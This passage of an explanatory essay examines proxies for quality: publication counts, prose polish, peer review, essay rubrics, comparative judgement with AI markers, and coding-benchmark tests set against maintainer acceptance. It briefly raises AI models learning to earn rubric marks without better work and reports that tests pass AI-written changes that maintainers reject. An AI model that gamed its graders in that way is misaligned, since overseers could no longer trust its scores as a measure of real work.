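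Butler checked several other explanations. Staff numbers had grown no faster than before. Reforms in 1988 had turned many colleges into universities, but the new universities produced less than a third of the extra papers. Hospitals, government laboratories and the national science agency, CSIRO, also did research but were not subject to the formula, and none of their publication trends changed at the same time. Within the universities, output rose in every field, and in most fields it rose fastest in the least cited journals. These comparisons are fairly persuasive evidence that the funding system raised the number of papers, although at least one of the controls, CSIRO, is imperfect because it was under financial pressures of its own.

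Butler's claim about impact rests on different evidence, a ranking of 11 wealthy countries by relative citation impact in which Australia fell from sixth place in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Relative citation impact is a country's share of the world's citations divided by its share of the world's papers (Gareev and Peker, 2023, *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*). A country with 2.8 percent of the papers and 2.1 percent of the citations would score 0.75, below the world average of 1. Butler concluded in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that universities had responded to a growing culture of evaluation by publishing more, and that the impact of their work had declined.

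### The dispute over impact

For more than a decade, people cited the Australian case as a standard example of a perverse incentive. Then van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, redid the analysis with longer series and rejected the original conclusion. They found that after the reforms Australia increased both its share of the world's papers and the average impact of its papers, so its total impact grew greatly. They argued that paying for output, if it affected quality at all, improved it.

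Part of the disagreement is about dates. The fall from sixth to tenth place was over by 1993, two years before publications entered the formula. A study that starts counting in 1995, and allows a few years for papers to be written and cited, excludes that fall. Van den Besselaar and colleagues therefore considered Butler's conclusion premature. Purnell (2019), in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*, reports Butler's reply that universities had known about the policy and changed their behaviour well before it took effect. Anticipation could plausibly explain a fall in 1992 or 1993, but it is less likely to explain a decline that began in 1988, especially as citations lag behind the papers they cite.

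The two sides also used different indicators, which can move in opposite directions, as an example with invented citation rates shows. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in each of Butler's four groups of journals, and that papers in these groups receive 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations on average. Its 400 papers receive 1,500 citations, or 3.75 each. If its output then grows by the percentages in the right-hand column of the table, it publishes 598 papers, which receive 1,994 citations. Its total impact has risen by a third, but its average has fallen to 3.3 citations per paper.

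Suppose next that papers in every group also attract 20 percent more citations than before, perhaps because the research has improved. The average rises to 4.0 despite the same shift towards less-cited journals. If the average in other countries has meanwhile risen by 30 percent, this country still falls in the rankings. An observer could truthfully describe it as publishing in less-cited journals, producing better-cited papers or falling behind its competitors.

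Butler conceded in her reply that Australian academics had also published more papers in high-impact journals, though that number grew more slowly, and she objected to the assumption that a paper in a low-impact journal must be poor. Her objection is fair, but it weakens the popular version of her own story, because a doubling of papers in low-impact journals does not by itself show that the work got worse.

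When Butler first released the figures, some people called them good news because Australia's presence in the best journals had also grown. She accepted that they might be right about the growth, but her main objection was that the government had meant to distribute money according to quality and had used a number that did not measure it.

Both sides accepted citations as a fairly reliable proxy for the scholarly quality of large groups such as universities or countries, and neither measured quality directly. Ben Martin, who tried to reconcile the two views in 2017, thought van den Besselaar and colleagues had somewhat overstated what Butler claimed. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation research, adds that many things change in a country at once, so a causal claim also needs evidence of how a national rule altered individual researchers' decisions and how those decisions added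 up to the national figures.

The Australian case still supports the claims that researchers produced more papers when papers brought in money, and that the increase was greatest where publication was probably easiest. It doesn't support the claim that good research gave way to bad, because the number of papers in the best journals also grew. That number should have fallen if researchers had sacrificed care for volume, as the analyst on piece rates did. Researchers might have published even more in those journals if Australia had never adopted the count, but nobody has the data to test that.

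### Other countries, and who defends a count

Norway pays universities for publications but tried to correct the obvious fault of counting them by paying more for those in a higher tier of outlets. In a 2016 comparison of Norway and Australia that *Science of science* describes, Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch found neither a fall in Norway's impact nor a shift towards lower-impact journals, and they credited the tiers. Van den Besselaar and Sandström disputed this in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017), arguing that the comparison's own evidence contradicted its conclusion. They deny that Australia's impact fell, so they see no damage that the tiers could have prevented.

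Gareev and Peker compared the number of publications per researcher with the quality of papers in Russian regions from 2009 to 2021, and the relationship depended on how quality was measured. Researchers published fewer papers in regions where a larger share of papers appeared in top-quarter journals. They published more in regions where papers received more citations than was normal for their field, although this relationship flattened out at higher levels. These are associations between regional averages, so they can't show whether any individual researcher gave up quality for quantity, or the reverse.

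In Indonesia, official guidelines from 2012 and 2014 encouraged academics seeking promotion to publish in internationally indexed sources. The guidelines did not distinguish between journal articles and conference papers, so conference papers were the easiest route because they are usually shorter and pass through review faster. Purnell found that the conference share of Indonesia's output then rose far above world levels, with no similar rise elsewhere in South East Asia. More of the conferences also took place in Indonesia. Later guidelines gave journal articles slightly more weight.

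In 1999 the Australian government proposed to drop its count of publications, saying in a ministerial paper that the measure had probably increased the volume of publication "at the expense of quality". The committee representing the universities objected. The main research fund was supposed to distribute 10 percent of its money by publications, but more than half of the universities, particularly the smaller ones, received a larger share of their allocation that way, and one received over 40 percent. The government kept the count and soon used it to distribute much more money, so that by 2002 an article was worth 3,307 dollars. Butler also reports a complaint from the University of Central Queensland that collecting and checking its list of publications cost more than the list earned.

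### When good writing stops being a good sign

Readers also use informal proxies for quality. An editor with a hundred manuscripts and little time may take careful, sophisticated prose as a sign of careful research. This proxy can fail even if no one sets it as a target, because such prose can become easy to produce.

Suppose 50 of 100 manuscripts are strong. Forty of the strong ones are well written, but only 15 of the weak ones are, because polishing takes time and skill that people who write weak papers less often have or spend. A well-written manuscript then has a 73 percent chance of being strong. If language models let almost everyone write well, so that 48 of the strong manuscripts and 45 of the weak ones are well written, the chance falls to 52 percent, and the editor learns almost nothing from the prose.

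Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post online, often before peer review). The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from three repositories: arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics, computer science and other fields; bioRxiv, for biology; and SSRN, mainly for social science and law.

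The researchers compared word frequencies to detect the use of language models. They took abstracts from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They then measured how often each word appeared in the human and machine-written sentences. If a word appears in 1 percent of human sentences, 10 percent of rewritten ones and 4 percent of the sentences in a new batch, a model probably wrote about a third of the new batch. The full method uses many words at once and finds the share of machine-written sentences that best accounts for the wording of each abstract. The researchers classed a paper as model-assisted if that share exceeded 10 percent.

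The 10 percent cutoff is a judgement, since no standard has been agreed. A commercial detector, GPTZero, gave broadly similar results on a sample of papers, with a correlation of 0.64. The method misses authors who edit a model's text heavily. It also doesn't show which co-author used the model, so Kusumegi and colleagues counted every author of a flagged paper as an adopter.

They then compared each adopter's monthly output before and after the first flagged paper with that of authors who never had one. They left out the core fields of AI research, which were growing fast anyway. Adopters' output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN, relative to the others. In a simpler model, the gain was about half a paper to one paper a year. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most. Their output on bioRxiv rose by 89 percent, compared with 40 percent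 for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of the increase probably comes from sound research that used to take longer to write up in a second language.

The comparison may exaggerate the gain. Authors count as adopters only if they posted a paper after ChatGPT appeared, so someone who left research in 2023 can only count as a non-adopter. Authors may also start using a language model just when they have a lot to write. Kusumegi and colleagues say that they "do not provide causal identification".

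### The reversal

To measure the complexity of the writing, they used a standard readability formula with its sign reversed:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835.

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about −17, while one with 25 words per sentence and 2.3 syllables per word scores about 13. The proxy for research quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

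Among papers without signs of a language model, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to be in print by then. The relationship reversed among model-assisted papers, which were more complex on average. The reversal remained when the researchers adjusted for field and month of posting, and when they counted syllables per word or promotional words instead of using the whole formula. The contrast was much weaker for sentence length alone, so the reversal comes mostly from vocabulary.

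Publication by a certain date is a rough proxy, because good papers can take longer than 18 months to appear and some authors never send theirs to a journal. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore repeated the test on submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes reviews even of papers it rejects. They had some 28,000 reviews, each with a score from 1 to 10, covering 7,243 submissions. Among model-assisted papers, more complex writing again went with lower scores.

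They conclude that complex machine-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". The reversal is good evidence that complex writing is no longer a favourable sign, but the data don't show that it disguises weak work. If the prose had fooled the reviewers, the complex papers would have scored well. The low scores may also have little to do with the science. Reviewers may recognise a language model's style and mark it down. Among the flagged papers, the most complex abstracts may be the ones in which a model wrote the largest share, so complexity may reflect how much authors left to the machine. If polish had only become easier to produce, the relationship between complexity and scores would have flattened. It turned negative, so papers that reviewers like less must have received more of the polish.

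Kusumegi and colleagues worry that if the quality of the writing no longer helps editors judge a paper, hurried editors may rely on the author's reputation or university instead. This would disadvantage the same researchers whom language models had helped to write in English.

### Two committees and the same papers

Experts can also read papers and judge them directly, as they do in peer review, rather than counting them or judging them by their prose. The organisers of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, have twice tested how consistently peer review works. Leading computer science conferences publish full papers and reject most submissions, so having a paper accepted at one matters as much to a career as publishing an article in a good journal.

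In 2014 the conference's programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split their reviewers into two committees, which independently reviewed and decided on the same set of papers, about a tenth of the submissions. In 2021 Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the exercise with more than five times as many papers. Two sets of reviewers assessed each paper, each set under a different area chair, who weighed the reviews and recommended a decision. The results appeared in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

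| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Splits expected if decisions were random | 39% | 35% |
| Acceptances that the other committee did not share | 49% | 51% |

Much of the agreement on three papers out of four comes from the high rejection rate. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on more than 60 percent of them. The real committees disagreed on about two-thirds as many papers as random ones would have. A second committee would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers.

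Most of this disagreement is noise. The design cannot reveal distortion, such as a bias toward fashionable topics that both committees share. It may also overstate the noise a little. If one committee cares more about mathematical depth and the other about practical use, their disagreement may reflect two defensible views of what makes a paper good.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence returned to the 2014 papers and estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective, meaning that it came from the particular reviewer rather than from anything reviewers agreed on. Scores were unrelated to later citations among the accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among the rejected papers, which they traced to where they eventually appeared. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad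 at identifying good ones. Part of the contrast may be statistical, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores and small differences between them are mostly noise. Citations are also the same disputed proxy as in the Australian case. Still, the finding fits the split decisions, which suggest that committees can recognise many weak papers but choose among the plausible ones partly by luck.

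More reviewers per paper would reduce the noise, but reviewers are scarce. Accepting fewer papers would probably increase the noise, according to the 2021 analysis, because more of the accepted list would then depend on fine distinctions that committees make inconsistently.

### Review as submissions multiply

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 9,122 in 2021, and the two experiments give no sign that its decisions became more arbitrary. Expert review can evidently grow a good deal without becoming less consistent, if the organisers recruit enough people. But the main conference received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that size.

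Noisy decisions also add to reviewers' workload. Suppose a middling paper has a 25 percent chance of being accepted by any competent committee. If its authors send it to four conferences in turn, the chance that at least one accepts it is 68 percent. They have good reason to keep trying, and each attempt takes several reviewers' time. When language models make papers easier to write and revise, resubmitting takes even less effort.

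Reviewers have started using language models as well. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs had screened the roughly 75,800 reviews written for the 2026 ICLR conference and classed about 21 percent of them as entirely machine-generated. Pangram sells detection software, and detectors make mistakes, so the figure is uncertain. If it is roughly right, a rising number of reviews is no longer evidence that experts are reading more papers, much as silent approvals kept pull requests moving at the software company.

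A more promising use of the same technology leaves people to judge the papers. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) describes a trial at ICLR 2025 in which a language model privately sent reviewers suggestions on some 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, such as making a vague criticism specific. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and other researchers who compared the versions without knowing which was which usually preferred the revised one. Clearer reviews should help authors improve their papers, but finding out whether they would also make two committees more likely to pick the same papers would take another experiment like those at NeurIPS.

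## Essays: marking by criteria and by comparison

A conference can tolerate two committees that disagree about half of the papers they accept, because authors can send a rejected paper elsewhere. An exam board can tolerate less disagreement, because thousands of students answer the same question, many people mark the answers, and every student expects the same standard. Examiners can't measure an essay's quality by counting, so they have had to find other ways to specify it.

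### Four ways to fix a standard

The Australian education researcher Royce Sadler set out four ways to specify a grading standard in a 1987 article and returned to the subject in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (1989). The simplest is a numerical cut-off, such as 70 marks out of 100 for the top grade. This is less exact than it looks, because someone still has to decide what earns a mark, and 70 on a hard paper may show more skill than 80 on an easy one.

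Markers can also rely on tacit knowledge, the unwritten sense of quality that experienced teachers build up by judging a lot of work and comparing their verdicts. Sadler calls this "guild knowledge". Teachers often struggle to describe what they are looking for but recognise it easily. Such standards shift with whatever the marker has just read, so a mediocre essay tends to get a lower mark after a run of excellent ones. Students also cannot see a standard that exists only in their teachers' heads.

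Exemplars are pieces of real work that illustrate a given level of quality. They are concrete, but one is not enough, because essays can be excellent in different ways and a student who sees only one exemplar may copy it. Showing the range takes more exemplars when there are more criteria that matter.

Verbal descriptions state what work at each level is like. Sadler's sample description of a high-quality essay includes accurate facts, plausible inferences and a whole that "hangs together well". Two teachers could accept this description and still disagree about whether a particular essay fits it. Sadler recommends using descriptions together with exemplars, which show what the words mean.

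### What a list of criteria leaves out

Sadler calls a criterion sharp if work passes abruptly from one state to another, as when a date is either right or wrong. Anyone with an answer key can apply a sharp criterion. A fuzzy criterion, such as originality, has no such break. An essay can be anything from wholly unoriginal to wholly original, and what counts as original depends on the question and on who is answering it, so only someone who has learned what "original" means in that setting can apply the criterion.

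Many teachers now mark essays with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring each one. Published essay rubrics commonly contain six to twelve criteria. Sadler found more than 50 criteria in use, from punctuation to "flair", and many of them overlap. Changing an essay's vocabulary, for example, usually changes its tone.

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues that no list of criteria fixed in advance can cover every ground on which a good judge decides. Sometimes the decisive quality of an essay is not on the list, and a marker with a rubric must then either ignore that quality or break the implied promise to students that only the listed criteria count. The alternative is *holistic judgement*, in which the marker judges the work as a whole and then explains the verdict using whichever criteria turned out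 to matter.

Adding up the scores can also rank a worse essay above a better one. Suppose a rubric gives up to 10 marks each for relevance, evidence, structure and style. A competent essay that scores 7 on everything gets 28. A polished essay on the wrong question that scores 2 for relevance and 9 for everything else gets 29. Sadler thinks polish cannot make up for failing to do the task. A rule requiring at least 5 on every criterion would fail this essay, but it would also fail a brilliant one that scores 4 for structure.

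A simple total of the scores also doesn't show how qualities combine. A joke that suits a light essay, for example, may spoil a solemn one. A longer list of criteria would make this problem worse by adding more combinations, and six criteria can already combine in 15 pairs and 42 larger groups.

According to Sadler, many markers read an essay once, form an overall view, and then adjust the scores on the separate criteria until the total produces the grade they think it deserves. The completed rubric then appears to explain a grade the marker had already chosen. Markers often agree on a grade but disagree about the criteria, so the scores are a poor guide to what a student should improve.

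These observations come from conversations with academics, so they don't show how often such things happen. The argument also assumes that when the marker's overall impression conflicts with the rubric, the impression is nearer the truth. Sadler acknowledges that in some other fields a simple formula has predicted outcomes as well as experts or better. He replies that researchers in those fields could check both against an independent result, such as a medical scan, whereas an essay has no such result. That is true, but it also means nobody can check the marker's judgement. His argument shows that rubrics omit things, but is less convincing that markers who judge an essay as a whole take the right omitted things into account.

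Sadler also acknowledges a limit to this argument. For some technical tasks, tests of whether a solution works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases may cover everything that "quality" means.

### Tacit knowledge and hidden bias

Sadler's account of unwritten criteria draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist, for example, usually can't explain how he or she stays upright. Polanyi argues that people rely on many particulars while attending to something else, and that focusing wholly on one particular destroys its meaning. On this account, a marker who stops to grade an essay's linking words may lose track of the argument they link.

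The weak version of this claim is that markers use criteria nobody has yet put into words, which better rubrics could gradually capture. The strong version, which Sadler thinks likely, is that some criteria can't be stated even in principle, so people can learn them only by judging work alongside those who already know them. The weak version is enough to explain why today's rubrics omit some criteria. The strong version is hard to test, because once someone states a criterion, it is no longer an example of one that can't be stated.

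A marker who cannot say why an essay is good may also be responding to something that should not count. Sadler lists such failings of holistic marking, including bias over race, ethnicity or gender, and the "halo" effect, in which teachers give better marks to students they like. Meadows, Cadwallader and colleagues (2025), in *What do I have to do to get the grade?*, report the argument that students from poorer or ethnic-minority families gain most from explicit criteria. They quote an earlier scholar's view that the best defence against unfair assessment "is openness". They also report the opposing worry that schools drill pupils on mark schemes and past papers, and conclude that perfect transparency is unachievable.

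The objection is a good reason to make markers explain their marks, but a rubric does not remove the bias. A prejudiced marker can give 6 rather than 8 for originality as easily as a B rather than an A. Hiding students' names probably does more to prevent this. The rubric does give students a specific score to dispute.

### How closely trained markers agree

*Inter-rater agreement* is how often, or how closely, independent graders agree about the same work. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, has unusually good data on it because exam boards constantly check their markers. Senior examiners agree a "definitive" mark for a student's answer, and the board then includes that answer in a marker's work without telling the marker. About one answer in twenty is a check of this kind.

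Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, analysed 16.4 million marks from the summer of 2017, nearly all of them from such checks. They estimated how likely students were to receive the grade that the definitive marks would have given them. The probability ranged from 96 percent in one mathematics qualification to 52 percent in one combining English language and literature. In every qualification, students had a better than 95 percent chance of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade.

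These figures depend on the width of the grades as well as on the markers. Suppose each grade covers 10 marks and the error in a script's total, relative to its definitive mark, has a standard deviation of 4 marks. A student in the middle of a grade then has a 79 percent chance of getting that grade, but a student exactly on a boundary has only about a 50 percent chance. If markers halve their errors, the chance for the student in the middle rises to 99 percent, while the chance for the student on the boundary hardly changes. An exam that bunches students together therefore does worse on this measure even if its markers are equally careful.

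The measure is also strict, because it accepts only one mark as correct when an essay may deserve any of several. Rhead and colleagues point out that the figures would be somewhat higher if the measure could include other defensible marks. But exam boards could also raise the figures without improving the marking, by choosing answers that are easy to mark. Allowing for both, essay marking is clearly much less consistent than mathematics marking, though far better than chance. In a 2025 reply to a parliamentary question, Ofqual described marking as generally good and comparable with marking in other countries.

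An exam board could make English markers agree almost perfectly by telling them to award one mark per quotation. That would reduce noise but add distortion, since students would soon fill their essays with quotations. Markers agree less in English than in mathematics partly because English exams ask students for something that markers have to judge.

### Choosing the better of two essays

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two essays and decides which is better, without using marks or criteria. This is called a *pairwise comparison*. Other judges compare other pairs, until each essay has been compared with several others. A computer then calculates the scores for the essays that make the judges' decisions as likely as possible.

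Comparing essays in pairs removes a common source of disagreement, which is that some markers are more severe than others. If a severe marker takes 10 marks off every essay, students who get that marker are at a disadvantage. But Whitehouse and Pollitt explain in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that a severe judge who thinks less of both essays in a pair will still prefer the same one.

The calculation usually rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If essays A and B have the numbers *a* and *b*, then

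P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*))).

Suppose A's number is 1 higher than B's. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the chance that a judge prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73 percent. The chance is 50 percent if the numbers are equal, 88 percent if A's is 2 higher, and 95 percent if it is 3 higher.

The formula can also be used in reverse to place essays on a scale from judges' decisions. Suppose judges prefer A to B in 15 comparisons out of 20, and B to a third essay, C, in 12 out of 20. The odds for A over B are 3 to 1, so the gap between them is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. The odds for B over C are 1.5 to 1, which gives a gap of about 0.41. A therefore stands 1.50 above C, and judges should prefer it to C 82 percent of the time, even though none of them has compared the two.

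If judges did compare A with C and split evenly, no set of numbers could match all three results. The computer would find the numbers that fit best, but the fit would still be poor. The poor fit might be due to chance, or the judges might value different things, so that no single scale describes what they think.

Only the differences between essays' scores matter in this model, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a weak class and a strong one can produce identical scales. To award grades, examiners must include some essays whose grades they already know, which serve as exemplars in Sadler's sense. AI developers use the same model to turn people's preferences between chatbot answers into rewards.

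### How far to trust the scale

Advocates often report a figure called scale separation reliability, which *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* explains as the proportion of "true" variance in the estimated numbers. If the numbers have a variance of 4, of which 0.4 comes from chance in the judges' decisions, the reliability is 3.6/4, or 0.9. Published values for essays are often about 0.9 or higher. In some studies of school writing, the scale has also correlated at 0.9 or more with scores from a rubric. This correlation suggests that the two methods rank most ordinary essays in much the same way, and that the conflicts Sadler describes are exceptions.

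Software that chooses pairs adaptively, matching essays that seem close so far, can make reliability look better than it is. It pairs essays this way because comparing the best essay with the worst provides almost no information. But suppose that 16 essays are equally good and the judges choose at random. If the software matches winners with winners, after four rounds one essay will have won every time, always against an opponent that had also never lost. The model places that essay far above the rest, though it was only lucky. With random pairs, an essay might still win four times, but its opponents would have mixed records, so its score would be less extreme. Adaptive pairing therefore exaggerates the differences between essays, which makes the scores look more reliable.

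In 2015, the assessment researcher Tom Bramley used simulations to demonstrate the inflation. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the dispute that followed and the changes the software's developers made in response. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), one company, Digital Assess, made its pairing less adaptive, and the largest platform, No More Marking, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

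Another estimate is harder to inflate in this way. Researchers divide the judges into two groups, build a separate scale from each group's decisions and see how closely the scales match. If the groups work from separate pairings, a chance pattern in one group's decisions is unlikely to recur in the other's. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, describe this estimate as one of the two in widespread use.

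Neither estimate would reveal a bias that all the judges share, such as a liking for neat handwriting. Researchers can test for such a bias by altering only one feature of a script and seeing whether the script's position changes. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* focuses on appearance, handwriting, spelling and grammar, and questions left blank rather than answered wrongly. Whether spelling should count depends on the exam, since it matters more in a test of writing than in a test of historical reasoning.

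Shared bias is more of a concern when judges decide quickly. No More Marking advertises decisions that take 27 to 34 seconds each. That may be enough for two short pieces by children, but it leaves little time to follow an argument. Advocates of comparative judgement say that people are better at comparing things than at rating them singly, but *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) finds that they have treated the psychological evidence for this superficially.

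### AI models as judges of essays

No More Marking first asked language models to give each piece of school writing a mark. In *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, the company says the models made baffling errors and often disagreed with the human consensus. They did much better when asked to choose between two pieces. In a trial reported by Schools Week, the AI agreed with 81 percent of 3,640 human decisions about writing by 11- and 12-year-olds. In the company's previous assessment of that age group, human judges had agreed with one another 87 percent of the time.

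Such percentages are hard to compare because agreement depends on how close the essays are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two independent judges will agree on 61 percent of pairs with a gap of 1 and 91 percent of pairs with a gap of 3. A difference between 81 and 87 percent could therefore come from the judges or from the essays. It is more reassuring that the AI's disagreements were concentrated in close pairs, where people disagree too.

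University essays have given worse results. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* found that AI systems put work in the same degree band as human markers only 35 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the university. They bunched their marks towards the middle and did worst on the best and weakest work. They also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with complex sentences, a wide vocabulary and many linking words. Cambridge's full report adds that the marks from different AI systems often agreed closely, and more closely with each other than with the human marks. A panel of AI markers could therefore look reliable while still giving long essays too much credit.

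*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026) found similar bunching. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026), the researchers had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays against seven criteria. The AI was more generous than human markers on average, but it gave strong essays lower marks than they did and weak essays higher ones. Its overall marks were often close to the human ones even where its scores on individual criteria were not, much as Sadler had observed among human markers.

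Bunching may help explain why AI models do better with pairs. Suppose a human marker gives three essays 45, 60 and 75, while an AI gives them 57, 62 and 67. British degree bands change at 50, 60 and 70, so the AI puts two of the three essays in the wrong band, but it orders all three pairs correctly. We can't tell from the trials whether bunching is the reason, because they used different models and very different writing. A model that favours longer essays would also do well on pairs as long as better writers tended to write more, and would do worse once students learned to pad their essays.

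Having people check the AI's marks is a safeguard, but it may use up the time that AI marking saves. Times Higher Education reported in *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) that early results from a trial by Jisc, a technology body for British universities and colleges, suggest human oversight is harder to arrange than it sounds.

### Explaining a grade

If a student asks why an essay got a B, a teacher who used a rubric can point to a score of 4 out of 10 for evidence, and the student can point to sources that the teacher overlooked. If the essay's best quality isn't on the rubric, the student will have a harder time using it to argue for a higher grade, because the rubric gives no marks for it.

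With comparative judgement, that quality could have won the essay some of its comparisons. But the teacher can explain the grade only by saying that judges preferred other essays. The judges may have had different reasons, and the scale doesn't record them. Judges could write their reasons down, but this would take time, and reasons written after a decision may be no more accurate than rubric scores adjusted to fit a grade.

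A teacher who wants to help a student write better needs criteria, or at least comments. An exam board that mainly wants a fair ranking can manage with comparisons and some essays of known grade. But criteria also show students how to earn marks without writing better essays, and this weakness matters more when an AI model trains against a rubric over thousands of attempts.

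## Code written by AI: passing tests and being accepted by maintainers

Sadler allowed that for some technical work, tests might cover everything that "quality" means, and computer code looks like work of that kind. Programmers routinely write small programs that run one part of their software on a known input and check the result. A project's collection of these programs, called its test suite, can check a change within minutes and usually gives the same result when run again.

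Reinforcement learning needs a grader like this because it involves so many attempts. Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 coding tasks and the model makes 16 attempts at each. An engineer who spent 20 minutes judging each of the 160,000 attempts would need about 27 years of full-time work. If the tests for each attempt take one minute, 300 computers can test all the attempts in about nine hours.

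This kind of training still improves models that have already had a lot of it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, took the model Kimi K3, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning for coding, and gave it more. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the resulting model scored 4 to 6 points higher than K3 on four coding benchmarks.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a change

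SWE-bench Verified, long one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, consists of 500 real bug fixes and other changes from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the model receives the project's code as it stood before the fix, along with the issue, which is the written report of the problem. It does not see the human fix or the tests that came with it. After the model writes its own change, the grader runs tests that failed because of the bug, to check that they now pass, and tests that passed before, to check that the change has not broken something else.

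Tests can require a calendar program to accept 29 February only in leap years, or a search to finish within a second. It is much harder to test whether the code reuses a function the project already has, whether a colleague can follow it, or whether it will be easy to modify next year. Even for behaviour, tests check only the cases that somebody thought of. Brand and Denain warn that a change can pass every test and still introduce new bugs, so the scores may be too high.

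The benchmark also covers a narrow range of work. Almost half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. The people who checked the tasks thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90 percent of them in under an hour. Because all the projects are public, models have probably been trained on much of their code.

### What the maintainers accepted

An open-source project's maintainers decide which changes go into it. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would accept changes that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told which changes came from AI and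 which from people. The AI-written changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025.

METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only about 68 percent of them, though on average they rated the human fixes as 90 percent of the way to being ready. They disagreed with their predecessors mostly about finishing touches, and a reviewer who is strict about those will reject good AI-written changes too.

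To allow for this, METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rate for each model by 68 percent. The pass rate on the automatic tests needs no adjustment, because every human fix passes them. METR reports an average gap between tests and maintainers of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of tasks, while maintainers accepted about 23 percent, or 34 percent after the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

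The gap remains substantial, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 fixes. Given sampling error, the true acceptance rate for such fixes could be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. Dividing by this rate also assumes that all of the noise comes from maintainers wrongly rejecting good changes. If they sometimes accepted bad changes by mistake, the models' adjusted scores are too high.

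Maintainers who refused a change chose one main reason: poor code quality, breaking code elsewhere in the project, or not properly fixing the problem. Poor code quality meant that the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The other two reasons reflect worse on the tests, because tests are supposed to check behaviour. As models improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, few additional changes became acceptable, but many that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

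METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an even chance of completing. It was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt per task, whereas a human contributor normally gets feedback and tries again. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. But METR asked them not to penalise missing tests, which made the models' code easier to accept.

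The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old. The 24-point gap may not apply to the much stronger models released since, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The study does not clearly show whether the gap was growing or shrinking. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but most of that difference disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best of their time.

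### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also fail a change that a maintainer would accept. In METR's study, maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues and thought the tests had rejected valid work on only one of them. Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty.

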